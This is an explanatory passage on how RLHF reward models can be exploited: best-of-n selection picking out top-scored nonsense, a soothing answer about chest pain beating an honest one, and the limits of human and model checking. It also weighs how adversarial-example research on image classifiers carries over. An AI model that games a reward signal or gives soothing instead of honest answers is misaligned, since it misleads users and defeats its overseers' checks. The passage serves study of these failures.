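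Ordinary users don't optimise their questions against a model, which is a good reason not to expect bizarre moral errors in everyday conversation. But a reward model in RLHF scores answers that training is pushing towards higher scores, and a stronger push makes its mistakes more likely to be selected. Suppose a reward model is accurate on 499 answers out of 500 but gives its top score to the other one, which is nonsense. If a chatbot writes ten answers and keeps the highest-scoring one, it will keep nonsense about 2% of the time. If it writes 1,000, it will do so about 86% of the time, even though the reward model is equally accurate. Normal RLHF is gentler than a deliberate search for failures. Bukharin and colleagues found that even a chatbot trained for too long often wrote good answers with minor quirks, such as excessive formatting.

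The third reply is that people can keep checking the results and correcting the reward model. This should work well for gibberish, which anyone can recognise, but less well when the checker sees only the answer and not its consequences. Someone comparing the two answers about chest pain might prefer the soothing one, and the new comparison would strengthen the mistake. Checking by people is also expensive, so developers often use another model. For one of the reward models that Bukharin and colleagues tested, people's rankings differed from the model's in 83% of cases, but a much larger Llama model's rankings differed in only 24%. Both models were from the Llama family, so they may have missed some of the same problems.

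Human checking is therefore most useful when people know what an answer led to and when someone looks for cases where the reward model might be wrong. One informed comparison between the honest and soothing answers would show that −*d* and −*u* are different concepts, which thousands of ordinary comparisons could not.

### How far the image results carry over

Image classifiers and reward models both learn a function from a limited set of human answers. Either can agree with people on ordinary examples, yet a search can find optimised examples where they disagree. This gap is the part of the work on classifiers that carries over best to teaching values. Training on the failures helps with both kinds of model, but only against failures like those the search finds.

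The details of perturbations carry over much less. Adversarial training assumes that a tiny change doesn't change the right answer, but in text, adding the word "not" can turn good advice into dangerous advice. A reward model trained to ignore all one-word changes would make the same kind of mistake as the digit classifiers that kept labeling a picture "3" after it had become a 5.

People also often disagree about whether an action is fair. Wynn and colleagues averaged the ratings of 20 English-speaking internet users in the United States for each value, and they caution that these don't represent everyone's views. When a reward model departs from such an average, it may have learned a pattern that no person would endorse, or its output may match the views of a minority of the raters. This ambiguity is rare with perturbed photographs, because people usually agree on what they show.
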